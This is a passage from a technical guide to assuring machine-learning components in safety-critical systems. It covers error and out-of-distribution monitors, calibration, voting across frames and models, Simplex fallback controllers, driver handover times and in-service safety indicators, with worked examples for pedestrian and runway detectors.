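An autoencoder works separately from the model, but a monitor can also use the model's own calculations. Before a classifier produces its output, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, its *features*. Developers calculate the average features *μ*꜀ for each class *c*, and a matrix *Σ* that records how the features vary together. For a new image with features *φ*, the monitor calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

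*D* = min꜀ (*φ* − *μ*꜀)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*φ* − *μ*꜀)

The matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 in the first feature adds 25 to *D*, while the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold, which developers can again set using the scores of ordinary held-out images.

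The method assumes that each class forms one compact group, and that strange inputs have strange features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the second assumption by training a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then using the distance to detect dogs. A dog scored as stranger than an ordinary image with probability 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training had not required the network to develop features that separate dogs from cats.

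Choosing better features helps only if developers know which unfamiliar inputs they need to detect. With larger image classifiers, Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images, which improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one model they examined closely, the features that worked best for one set made detection worse for others.

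A simpler monitor records the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training data and raises an alarm if any feature of a new image falls outside its range. It can work without a tuned threshold, but a few unusual training images can widen the ranges. Guérin and colleagues therefore left out the images that the model misclassified during training. For one network, this removed 127 of 50,000 images. Across their experiments, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

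### Confidence and calibration

Many monitors use the model's confidence in its own output. A classifier gives each class *k* a score *z*ₖ and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest probability is below a threshold *τ*. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier for cats and dogs must divide this total between cat and dog even when the picture shows an aeroplane. Li and colleagues point out that it may label the aeroplane as a cat or a dog with high confidence if the image contains a feature that normally separates the two animals. It may also have low confidence in an ordinary but ambiguous image, so low confidence does not imply that the input is OOD.

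For error monitoring, the probability should match how often the model is right. A *calibrated* model is correct on about 900 of every 1,000 outputs to which it gives 90% confidence. Developers check this by sorting *n* held-out outputs into groups by confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b/*n*) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of outputs in group *b*. If the model is overconfident, developers can divide every score *z* by a constant greater than 1 before applying softmax, which lowers the confidences.

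With calibrated confidence, engineers can set the threshold by comparing the harm from each kind of error. If accepting a wrong output does 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the monitor should accept only outputs with more than 95% confidence, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. But calibration doesn't necessarily make the monitor better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. For example, dividing a two-class model's scores by a positive constant can improve calibration, but it leaves the outputs in the same order of confidence.

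A model can be calibrated on average but overconfident in a particular situation, such as when a pedestrian is partly outside the image. Checking calibration on ordinary images also does not show how reliable the model's confidence will be on unusual ones.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods can turn any strangeness score, such as a reconstruction error, into an alarm with a known limit on false alarms. Developers set aside *n* ordinary inputs that played no part in building the model or the monitor, and calculate their scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. A new input with score *s* receives the p-value

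*p* = (1 + number of *s*ᵢ that are at least *s*) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm if *p* is at most a chosen level *α*. With *n* calibration inputs, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so an *α* of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration inputs.

If the new input is *exchangeable* with the calibration inputs, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the chance of a false alarm is at most *α*. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that gave every input a random score would also satisfy it, without detecting anything.

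Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a moving camera. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one drive provide far less information than 999 frames from separate drives. Conditions may also differ between calibration and use. Dario and colleagues set limits on four image properties from their training data, giving 1% as an example of the share to cut off. Even a 1% cut at both ends of each range should reject no more than 8% of similar images. But the monitor rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, which showed different runways and included some approaches outside the ODD.

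### Whether OOD detection is the right target

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should detect the model's errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute, partly because nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%, with no obvious point at which the images became unfamiliar.

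They also tested how useful OOD detection would be if it worked perfectly. They knew which images came from outside the original data set, so they could simulate a detector that never made a mistake. They applied it in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. The images contained new classes, changes such as blur, or deliberate attacks. With new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in the median scenario, and it did worse on altered and attacked images.

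Even the result for new classes probably overstates performance in ordinary use, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a model is wrong on 600 of 10,000 familiar images. If testers add 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the model must get wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If they add only 100, it catches 100 of 700, or 14%. Most inputs to a working system are familiar, so most of its errors may be on familiar inputs.

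Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors and found that OOD tests did not reliably show which ones detected errors best. For monitors that needed a threshold, they used the value that worked best on each test. Developers cannot do this before release, since they don't yet know which inputs the model will get wrong.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, judges monitors by the errors they reject and notes that even training data usually contain some. Li and colleagues argue that many popular methods do not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because they measure unusual features or low confidence instead. Dario and colleagues count a monitor as an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor only if it examines the input itself. They would judge any monitor that uses the model's features or outputs by the errors it detects.

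OOD monitors are still useful in a safety case because they can help show that the system is operating where the verification evidence applies. But G6.8 is about detecting erroneous behaviour, so a good score on an OOD test does not show that G6.8 is met.

### Safety gained and availability lost

A monitor that rejected every output would let no errors through, but the system would be useless. Dario and colleagues therefore use three measures, each as a share of all *n* images:

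- Safety gain = images where the model is wrong and the monitor rejects / *n*
- Residual hazard = images where the model is wrong and the monitor accepts / *n*
- Availability cost = images where the model is right and the monitor rejects / *n*

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate.

The detector was a small model trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. A result counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with it was below 0.7. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checked brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the number of edges. The error monitor used boxes around the detector's features.

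The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Model wrong, as a share of rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The model was wrong on 20.2% of all images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in the last column. The ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than this at finding errors in ordinary images, while the error monitor did nearly twice as well. Together, the three caught almost half the errors but rejected 41% of the images. The model was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability remains too low for safety-critical use.

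The OOD monitor was more useful on damaged images. The researchers added noise, fog, brightness and two kinds of blur at three strengths each, without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. The monitor rejected almost every noisy image and caught all the errors in them, but it often rejected too many images. In the thickest fog, it rejected 95% of images although the model was right on 71%. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the model's error rate to 39%, but the monitor caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because the blur had little effect on the four properties the monitor checked.

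### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that seems low for a single image can be unacceptable over a journey. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a rate of 1% means 1,080 false alarms an hour. The runway error monitor wrongly rejected 6.6% of the test images, or about 7,100 an hour if it ran at the same frame rate. To limit a system to one false alarm in ten hours, developers would need a rate below one in a million images.

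The hourly total does not show how the alarms are spread. A thousand isolated alarms might each discard one image and do little harm, but a thousand in a row could leave the system without images for 33 seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row would delay a genuine alarm by only 67 milliseconds and, if false alarms were independent, would reduce them from 1,080 an hour to about one every nine hours. It would do little about false alarms caused by low sun, which can affect hundreds of consecutive images.

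SMIRK permanently rejects an object after one alarm, so a single false alarm could make it ignore a real pedestrian. Its detector may process 40 images in the four seconds before a possible collision. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in those four seconds would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

The share of genuine alarms also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error on one image in 1,000, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also rejects 1% of correct outputs. In 100,000 images, it would catch 95 errors and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of the alarms would be genuine. This matters when the response to an alarm is itself risky, as emergency braking is.

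### Evidence that monitoring is sufficient

To support G6.8, developers need to show that a monitor can detect each error recorded in the erroneous behaviour log. SMIRK's safety case doesn't show this for pedestrians missed at the edge of the picture, since the autoencoder examines only detections. A better monitor might compare the camera with the radar and raise an alarm when the radar detects an object that the camera has not identified. It would also raise alarms for harmless differences, such as when the object is a cone.

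Developers then have to measure how often the monitor catches that error. If it catches 59 independent examples in a row, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar errors. The examples should come from separate encounters, since ten images of the same missed pedestrian are closer to one example than ten. A good model makes few errors, so collecting enough real ones may take a long time. Artificially damaged images are easier to produce, but they support the claim only if they cause the same kinds of error that occur in real use.

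The test data must also be separate from the data used to choose the threshold. Developers should run the test on the installed model, because quantisation may make the threshold unsuitable. They should record how long each alarm takes, because G6.8 sets no time limit.

Developers also need evidence about how far the monitor's failures coincide with the model's:

P(undetected error) = P(model wrong) × P(no alarm | model wrong)

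The last term is the chance that the monitor raises no alarm on an input the model gets wrong. This can be much higher than the monitor's miss rate in a general test. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the monitor missed 10% of unfamiliar images in an OOD test. Multiplying the two suggests that 0.5% of inputs lead to undetected errors. But if the monitor misses 80% of the model's errors, the rate is 4%.

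In the runway study, the error monitor caught 20% of the model's errors on clean images. As noise increased, the model's error rate rose to 82% and the monitor caught only 6% of the errors, because noise disrupted the features that both relied on. When brightness increased instead, the monitor caught a larger share of errors, reaching 34% at the highest level. Developers therefore have to test for shared failures under each disturbance they expect.

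Combining different monitors can catch more errors. On clean images, the three runway monitors individually caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. Together they caught 48%, close to the 51% expected if their detections were independent. But monitors that do not use the model's features can still share its weaknesses. SMIRK's autoencoder is a separate network, but it relies on the same camera and was trained on the same simulated people. The runway ODD monitor used position data instead of images, so camera noise did not affect it, but it could not detect that noise either.

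G6.8 requires monitoring to identify *any* predicted behaviour that could breach a safety requirement. Range checks can support this for conditions that sensors measure reliably, but the published results for learned monitors fall far short of it. A developer who relies on learned monitors should instead claim a measured detection rate for each logged error, then show that the errors the monitors miss and the correct outputs they reject together stay within the ML safety requirement.

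## Keeping the system safe when the model is wrong

The three runway monitors together missed about half of the model's errors, and even a perfect monitor only raises an alarm, so the rest of the system has to stop errors from causing harm. In the 2021 version of AMLAS, engineers design for *erroneous behaviour*, meaning wrong model outputs or faulty model inputs that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues trace faulty inputs to noise and uncertainty in other components, a complex environment, and deliberate interference. A camera that keeps sending the same image therefore belongs in the erroneous behaviour log, even if the model processes that image correctly.

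The 2025 version has no such log and leaves recovery to the designers of the wider system, who need the same analysis.

### From a predicted error to a response

Developers start with the wrong outputs in their test results and group them by condition, because an average miss rate does not show which people the model misses. They then use hazard analysis to add possible errors that did not appear in testing. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, suggests prompting engineers with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other". Engineers applying these words to a detector's bounding boxes might consider a missing box, an extra box, one that is far too large, or one that belongs to an earlier image.

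Engineers then trace each error through the system to a hazard, work out how much time remains at that point, and choose a response that can be completed in that time. The entries below show the result for a pedestrian detector.

| Predicted error | How developers learn of it | What could follow | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses people at the edge of the image | Verification results, grouped by position | No braking for someone stepping in from the side | Slow down if the radar reports an object there that the camera has not identified |
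| Loses a person behind a post for a few images | Integration tests | Braking starts late or stops early | Remember the person for a short time |
| Takes a traffic cone for a person | Verification results | Unnecessary emergency stop | Reject the detection with a separate check |
| Receives the same image repeatedly | Hazard analysis | The car reacts to a scene that has changed | Switch the function off and tell the driver |
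| Does not recognise someone lying in the road | Hazard workshop | No braking | Brake for any solid obstacle, whatever its class |

Each response can itself cause harm, so it needs the same analysis as the error. For example, slowing down for every unidentified radar object could make the car brake for roadside signs.

A simple formula helps to decide where more work would pay off. If the error occurs in a share *e* of encounters, the system detects a share *d* of these errors in time, and the response prevents harm in a share *r* of the detected cases, the remaining risk is at most

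*e* × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × (1 − *r*)]

If the model makes one error in every 1,000 encounters, 90% of errors are detected, and the response to a detected error works 95% of the time, up to 14.5 encounters in 100,000 could still end in harm. A perfect response would reduce this only to 10, because 10 of the 100 errors would go undetected.

### Masking, detecting and limiting

A system *masks* an error when it combines the wrong output with other information and so behaves as if the model had been right. A vote over several images does this even if nobody knows which image the model got wrong. The system *detects* an error when it recognises that something is wrong, which helps only if a response follows. It *limits* the harm from an error by restricting what any output can cause, whether or not it recognises the error.

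Adelard's examples of limits include software that caps an output at a maximum value and a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow. A safety argument that relies on such a limit holds only if every output within it is safe, including every combination of outputs. For example, a cap on the drug dose that a model may recommend limits an overdose, but a patient who needs the drug can still receive too little.

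If the system masks every gap in the detector's output, the car may drive smoothly while the detector gets steadily worse. The system should therefore record the errors it masks, so that engineers can see the decline before the masking fails.

### Voting over several frames

The 2021 guidance's majority vote, for a detector that is right in 80% of images, has no fixed series length. With five images and independent errors, the chance that at least three are right is

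10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The vote would cut the error rate from 20% to 5.8% if errors in the five images were independent, but consecutive images of the same person in the same light are far from independent. Suppose one encounter in ten is hard, perhaps because the person wears dark clothes against a dark wall, and the detector is right in only 10% of the images from those encounters. If it is right in 87.8% of the images from the other encounters, its average accuracy is still 80%.

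| Encounters | Share of encounters | Right in a single image | Right after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 87.8% | 98.5% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 88.7% |

The error rate after voting is 11.3%, about twice the figure for independent errors. Voting also makes the hard encounters worse, because the wrong detections outnumber the few correct ones, and the car misses more than 99% of these pedestrians. A longer series cannot solve the problem, because as it grows, the detection rate approaches 100% in easy encounters and 0% in hard ones, so the overall rate can never exceed 90%.

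A test on images from unrelated encounters would give 80% in both cases, so developers have to keep the images of each encounter together and count the encounters in which the vote fails.

They could also require only one detection in five images, in which case the car would find 41% of the pedestrians in hard encounters. But if the detector also reports a non-existent person in 1% of empty images, independently each time, this rule produces a false detection in 4.9% of series of five empty images, compared with 0.001% for the majority rule. The choice depends on how much harm a missed pedestrian does compared with an unnecessary stop.

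Voting also takes time. With ten images a second, the third detection arrives at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time. Waiting for all five images takes 0.4 seconds, or 8 metres. A faster camera shortens the wait, but its consecutive images are even more alike, so their errors are more likely to occur together.

### When ignoring a disappearance becomes dangerous

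The 2021 guidance suggests that the system keep track of a pedestrian it briefly fails to detect. This works if the first detection was right, the gap is short and the person's movement is predictable.

The remembered position quickly becomes outdated. In half a second, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 0.75 metres, and someone running at 4 metres per second moves 2 metres, which can be enough to take them from the kerb into the car's path. The system therefore has to predict the person's movement and enlarge the area where they might be with every missing image. If two people cross behind the obstacle, it may also assign the remembered path to the wrong person.

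A more serious danger comes when the memory expires. The guidance applies the rule only for "a small number of frames", but a van can hide a pedestrian for several seconds. If a person falls in front of a car whose detector recognises only upright people, the rule keeps them in memory for half a second, then the system drops them while they are still lying in the road.

Engineers could require positive evidence that a person has gone before the system deletes the record of them, such as a sensor reading from the empty road surface where the person was. The system would then also keep false detections for longer, and the car might brake for someone who was never there. Requiring several detections before creating a record reduces that risk but adds the delay that voting causes. Requiring evidence before deletion also doesn't protect a pedestrian who first appears from behind the van, because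 the system has no earlier record to keep.

### Several models, shared errors

A system can give one image to several models instead of comparing several images. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested this in a driving simulator. They measured the share of errors common to all the models, counting both missed objects and false detections. No voting rule can correct an error that every model makes. They also calculated mean average precision for the boxes that at least half the models produced.

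| Different models on the same image | Errors common to all models | Score after voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.522 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.580 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.560 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.609 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.559 |

Each added model reduced the common errors, but the voted score rose and fell. The fifth model had the lowest individual score. RetinaNet, the third model, scored 0.588 alone. The best vote scored only slightly higher, and the vote of all five scored lower.

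The kind of model mattered more than the number of models. YOLOv8n shared 15.6% of errors with another model from the YOLO family and 7.8% with FCOS, a detector of a different design. The published figures imply that independent errors would have overlapped in at most about 4% of cases for the first pair and 3% for the second. Even the pair with different designs failed together more than twice as often as independence would predict.

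Using one model with five camera positions did worse. Common errors fell from 19.4% to 9.7%, but the voted score also fell, from 0.522 to 0.374. Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects in the central view, so part of the decline in score probably comes from bounding boxes that shifted with the viewpoint. A car's software would need to correct for that shift before counting votes.

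Studies of language models found the same problem in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Voting seems more useful in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), where a vote among three programs written by AI agents cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, even though the programs' failures were correlated.

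The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The programming study compared the vote with an average program, and 27 of its 48 programs had no failures. A vote usually performs better than its average member but can perform worse than its best member. A team that can identify a clearly better model should compare any vote with that model. Redundancy is more valuable when the team cannot tell which model will fail on the next input.

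Different models also fail together if they receive the same bad data, as five detectors behind one dirty lens would. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that diversity does not remove a common failure when every participant uses the same faulty evidence.

### Responses and their limits

Voting and memory can mask some errors. For the others, engineers choose among responses that differ greatly in the time they need.

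| Response | Condition for success | Time | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | The wrong output breaks a rule that real objects obey | Milliseconds | The output is wrong but looks ordinary |
| Second sensing channel | The other sensor fails under different conditions | Usually a fraction of a second, plus the braking time | Both sensors fail together |
| Simple verified controller | It can still keep the system safe at the moment it takes over | It must take over before the last safe moment | It takes over too late, or its proof assumes the wrong road or vehicle |
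| Degraded operation | A slower or narrower task is safer and does not need the failed part | Seconds | The reduced service creates a hazard |
| Safe stop | A safe place to stop is within reach | Seconds in the lane, longer to reach a lay-by | The stationary vehicle is itself a hazard |
| Handover | The person is alert, informed and able to act | Often ten seconds or more for a driver | The person reacts late, or accepts a wrong output |

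A plausibility check can use geometry. If a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres appears 85 pixels high. A box 300 pixels high at that distance would mean a person 6 metres tall, so the system can reject it. Checks can also compare successive outputs. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that detect sudden changes of label or objects that disappear. These rules need little computation and are easy to review, but they can reject real people in unusual positions, such as someone on a ladder.

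The benefit of a second sensor depends on how engineers combine it with the first. SMIRK's camera examines only what its radar has reported, so both must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes. If the radar missed 2% of pedestrians and the camera component independently missed 3.2%, the system would miss 5.1%. If either sensor could trigger braking alone, the system would miss 0.06%, but a false alarm from either would also stop the car. Engineers must also check for shared failures, since heavy rain can impair several kinds of sensor at once.

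### A simple controller in reserve

In a *Simplex* architecture, also called run-time assurance, the learned controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether the system is approaching an unsafe state. If it is, a simpler controller takes over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that this simpler controller typically halts the system or performs basic safe operations, and that engineers must design the switching rule for each system.

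Adelard doubts that a conventional backup will usually be possible for AI, because anyone who could write ordinary software for the task would use it instead of AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) answers that the safe controller need not perform the same function as the learned one. A car's learned controller must distinguish a child from a litter bin to drive well, but its safe controller only has to detect that something solid is ahead in order to stop. This works for braking but not for every task. No simple program can diagnose cancer in a tissue sample, so a safe fallback there is to leave the diagnosis to a pathologist.

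The switching rule depends on the last moment at which the backup can still succeed. For a car with speed *v*, reaction delay *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*s* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 35 metres to stop. If it switches to the backup when the obstacle is 30 metres away, it will hit the obstacle even if the backup works perfectly. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 56 metres. A proof that assumes a dry road can be mathematically correct and still not guarantee that the car stops in time on a wet one. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that controllers with formal proofs can behave unsafely in practice if the model behind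 the proof contains errors.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a version for perception. A conventional algorithm examines data from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and overrides the learned system if that system has missed an obstacle. The algorithm provably detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The guarantee covers a person 1.7 metres tall up to 160 metres away, but someone lying down, 0.3 metres high, only within 20 metres. With the delay and dry-road braking above, a car can stop within 20 metres from at most about 53 km/h. On a road with a limit of 70 km/h, the car must slow down or give up the guarantee for people on the ground.

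The earlier design could override the learned system only with a full stop, even when a gentler action would have been safe. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety layer send its limits back to the learned system and request a new action. If the new action passes the check, the car uses it. Otherwise, the safety layer stops the car. The second attempt must finish while the car still has enough distance to stop safely.

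A cautious backup also restricts the learned controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that the learned controller can work only in states from which the backup is certified to recover. They enlarge this set of states by choosing among several safe controllers as conditions change. A *safety filter* adjusts the learned controller's commands instead of replacing it, but can cause chattering, in which the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

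### Slowing down and stopping

Degraded operation works best when reducing service greatly reduces risk. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, halving a car's speed from 20 to 10 metres per second cuts the braking distance from 29 metres to 7. The lower speed helps even if the detector remains unreliable, because the car has more time to respond to a late detection. But on a motorway, driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) endangers the car's occupants and the drivers behind it. Similarly, a hospital that sends every doubtful scan to a specialist may delay care for patients whose scans are urgent.

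The reduced service also has to work without the failed part. If glare has blinded the camera, a plan that relies on that camera to drive slowly to the next lay-by has the same problem as normal driving. Stopping in the lane needs less perception, but it may be the worst choice in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

### Handing over to a person

The system can warn the driver well before the dusk handover described in the 2021 guidance, because the light fades slowly, but it has no time to do so if an error appears when a pedestrian steps out.

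*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines *takeover time* as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found a mean of 2.72 seconds, with individual means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another source gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. If many of those drivers were professionals already watching the road, ordinary drivers would probably take longer.

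Drivers also need time to complete a safe manoeuvre after their first deliberate input. The *time budget* is the time from the request to take over until the automation reaches its limit. Researchers often use 7 seconds, which Liang and colleagues consider potentially too short. The studies they compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds, which leaves an average of 6 seconds after the driver has responded. One study in the review found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking control to keep collisions below a chosen rate.

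An average response time hides the few drivers who take much longer than the rest. Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale. Only about 2% of drivers would exceed the 7 seconds allowed, but 36% would have less than 4 seconds left to act. A safety case that counts every response within 7 seconds as a success would therefore greatly overstate how well the handover works.

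Engineers cannot simply give drivers more time to take over, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Drivers also tend to respond more slowly when they have more time. In one study, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) caps that buffer. The prediction may be wrong for a driver who has fallen asleep, so the car needs another response if nobody takes over.

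SMIRK shows the limit of handing control to the driver. Its detector starts work less than four seconds before a possible collision. Even if the alarm came immediately, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond would have about 1.3 seconds left. The driver can therefore only supplement automatic emergency braking.

### When people stop checking

A clinician usually has more time than a driver, but may not use it to look for errors. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency warns in *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control. Users may examine outputs less closely as they become familiar with a consistently accurate system. The warning draws on the agency's work with seven AI products between April 2025 and March 2026.

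Uncaught errors can rise sharply when human checking weakens, even if the model does not change. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians catch 90% of the errors, leaving 0.2% of cases with an uncaught error. If they later catch only half, the rate rises to 1%. If an update instead halves the model's error rate to 1%, but clinicians trust it more and catch only 40% of its errors, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.6%, three times the original.

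Adelard adds that trust built on simple cases may be misplaced on difficult ones. People also need time and expertise to find errors, yet organisations often introduce AI to handle more work or to employ less skilled staff. Too many false alarms can also lead people to ignore the system when it is right.

The reliability of human checking affects the safety argument well before deployment. In stage one, the 2021 guidance asks developers to consider human fallback when they allocate safety requirements to the ML component, and to account for people's tendency to defer to automation. If the tolerable rate of uncaught errors is 0.2% and clinicians catch 90% of errors, the model may be wrong in 2% of cases. If they catch half, it may be wrong in only 0.4%. A developer who relies on human checking should therefore measure how many errors people catch, for example by inserting cases with known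 errors into a training or test workload, and repeat the measurement once users are familiar with the system.

### An acceptable response when no safe state exists

Claim G6.9 in the 2021 argument is that the system can respond acceptably to any erroneous behaviour its monitors reveal. Hawkins and colleagues mention redundancy and safe degraded operation, and ask for evidence that the response is "sufficiently safe". This is easiest to show if the system can always reach a safe state. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a car in a tunnel has nowhere safe to stop. A machine that controls a patient's blood-pressure drug cannot safely switch off, and continuing the last dose may also be dangerous if the patient's condition is changing.

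Bansal and colleagues' proof assumes that there is a set of states from which the safety layer can always find a safe action that keeps the system in the set, and that the system starts there. The car then uses either an action that has passed the check or the safe action that the proof assumes exists. The conclusion follows easily, so almost all the engineering work is in showing that the assumptions are true.

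For G6.9, developers must do part of that work before any error occurs. For stationary obstacles, a car is in such a set if it can always stop within the distance its sensors reliably cover. If it cannot drive through a tunnel after a camera failure, it should not enter one while relying on that camera alone. These restrictions keep a safe action available, which a better alarm inside the tunnel would not do.

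Some situations still leave no harmless option. In one of SMIRK's simulated collisions, braking cut the car's speed from 11 metres per second to 3.1. That removed about 92% of its kinetic energy, so braking was a good response even though it did not prevent the collision. Developers need to compare such a response with the alternatives before calling it acceptable.

Suppose continuing at reduced speed leads to a crash in 1% of cases after a genuine error and in none after a false alarm, while stopping in the lane leads to an equally severe crash in 0.2% of cases either way. Stopping is then better only if more than 20% of alarms are genuine. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 9% of alarms were genuine, so the car should slow down and continue. With a different monitor on the same road, the share of genuine alarms could exceed 20%, and the car should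 then stop.

If substantial risk remains even with the best response, Adelard allows a third kind of argument, that the AI prevents or reduces greater risks than it creates and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. An emergency brake that misses some pedestrians may still save many whom the driver would have hit. The comparison must also include people hurt by unnecessary stops, who would have been safe without the system. If the system's owners cannot justify the remaining harm in some situation, they must exclude that situation from the operational design domain.

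## Monitoring safety performance in service

Whether stopping in the lane is safer than driving on depends on rates that developers can only estimate before release, such as how often the model is wrong. *In-service monitoring* means measuring these rates in real use over weeks or months. An alarm on a single input makes the car respond at once, but engineers need the measured rates to know whether the car is missing more pedestrians this winter than its requirement allows.

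In the 2021 version of AMLAS, such measurements are the evidence for G6.7, the claim about behaviour observed in operation. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues combine online monitoring with *offline monitoring*. Online monitoring checks whether the component currently meets its safety requirements, while offline monitoring looks for changes in the environment or the organisation that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

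A pedestrian detector can still meet its requirements after they have become too weak. Suppose it still misses only the permitted share of pedestrians, but drivers have come to rely on it and watch the road less. Engineers assumed in the hazard analysis that drivers would prevent many collisions, so the same miss rate now leads to more injuries. Engineers have to study drivers, accident records and changes in traffic, such as the spread of electric scooters, because measuring the detector cannot reveal that its requirements have become too weak.

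### Three indicators for the pedestrian detector

A *safety performance indicator* consists of a measure, a threshold and the claim in the safety case that a breach would call into question. Average processing time, for example, becomes an indicator only when someone sets a threshold for it and links it to the claim that the car brakes in time.

The indicators below are illustrative. An "encounter" is an occasion when a pedestrian is on a collision course with less than four seconds left.

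| Measure | Threshold | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Dangerous misses:* encounters in which the component detects the pedestrian too late to brake, or never | 1 in 10,000 encounters | The component meets its safety requirement for missed pedestrians |
| *Unnecessary stops:* emergency braking with nobody on a collision course | 1 per 100,000 km | Unnecessary braking stays within its tolerable rate |
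| *Late first detections (early warning):* encounters in which the camera needs more than half a second to confirm a pedestrian reported by the radar | 2% of encounters | People on the road resemble those in the verification data |

The early-warning indicator is useful because late detections are common and usually harmless. In 40,000 encounters, a rate of 2% gives 800 late detections, with a standard deviation of about 28. A 10% increase, to 880, would therefore be noticeable, while the same relative increase in dangerous misses, from 4 to 4.4, would not. However, developers need evidence that the two rates rise together, because a detector that does not recognise people lying in the road may miss them without any earlier rise in late detections.

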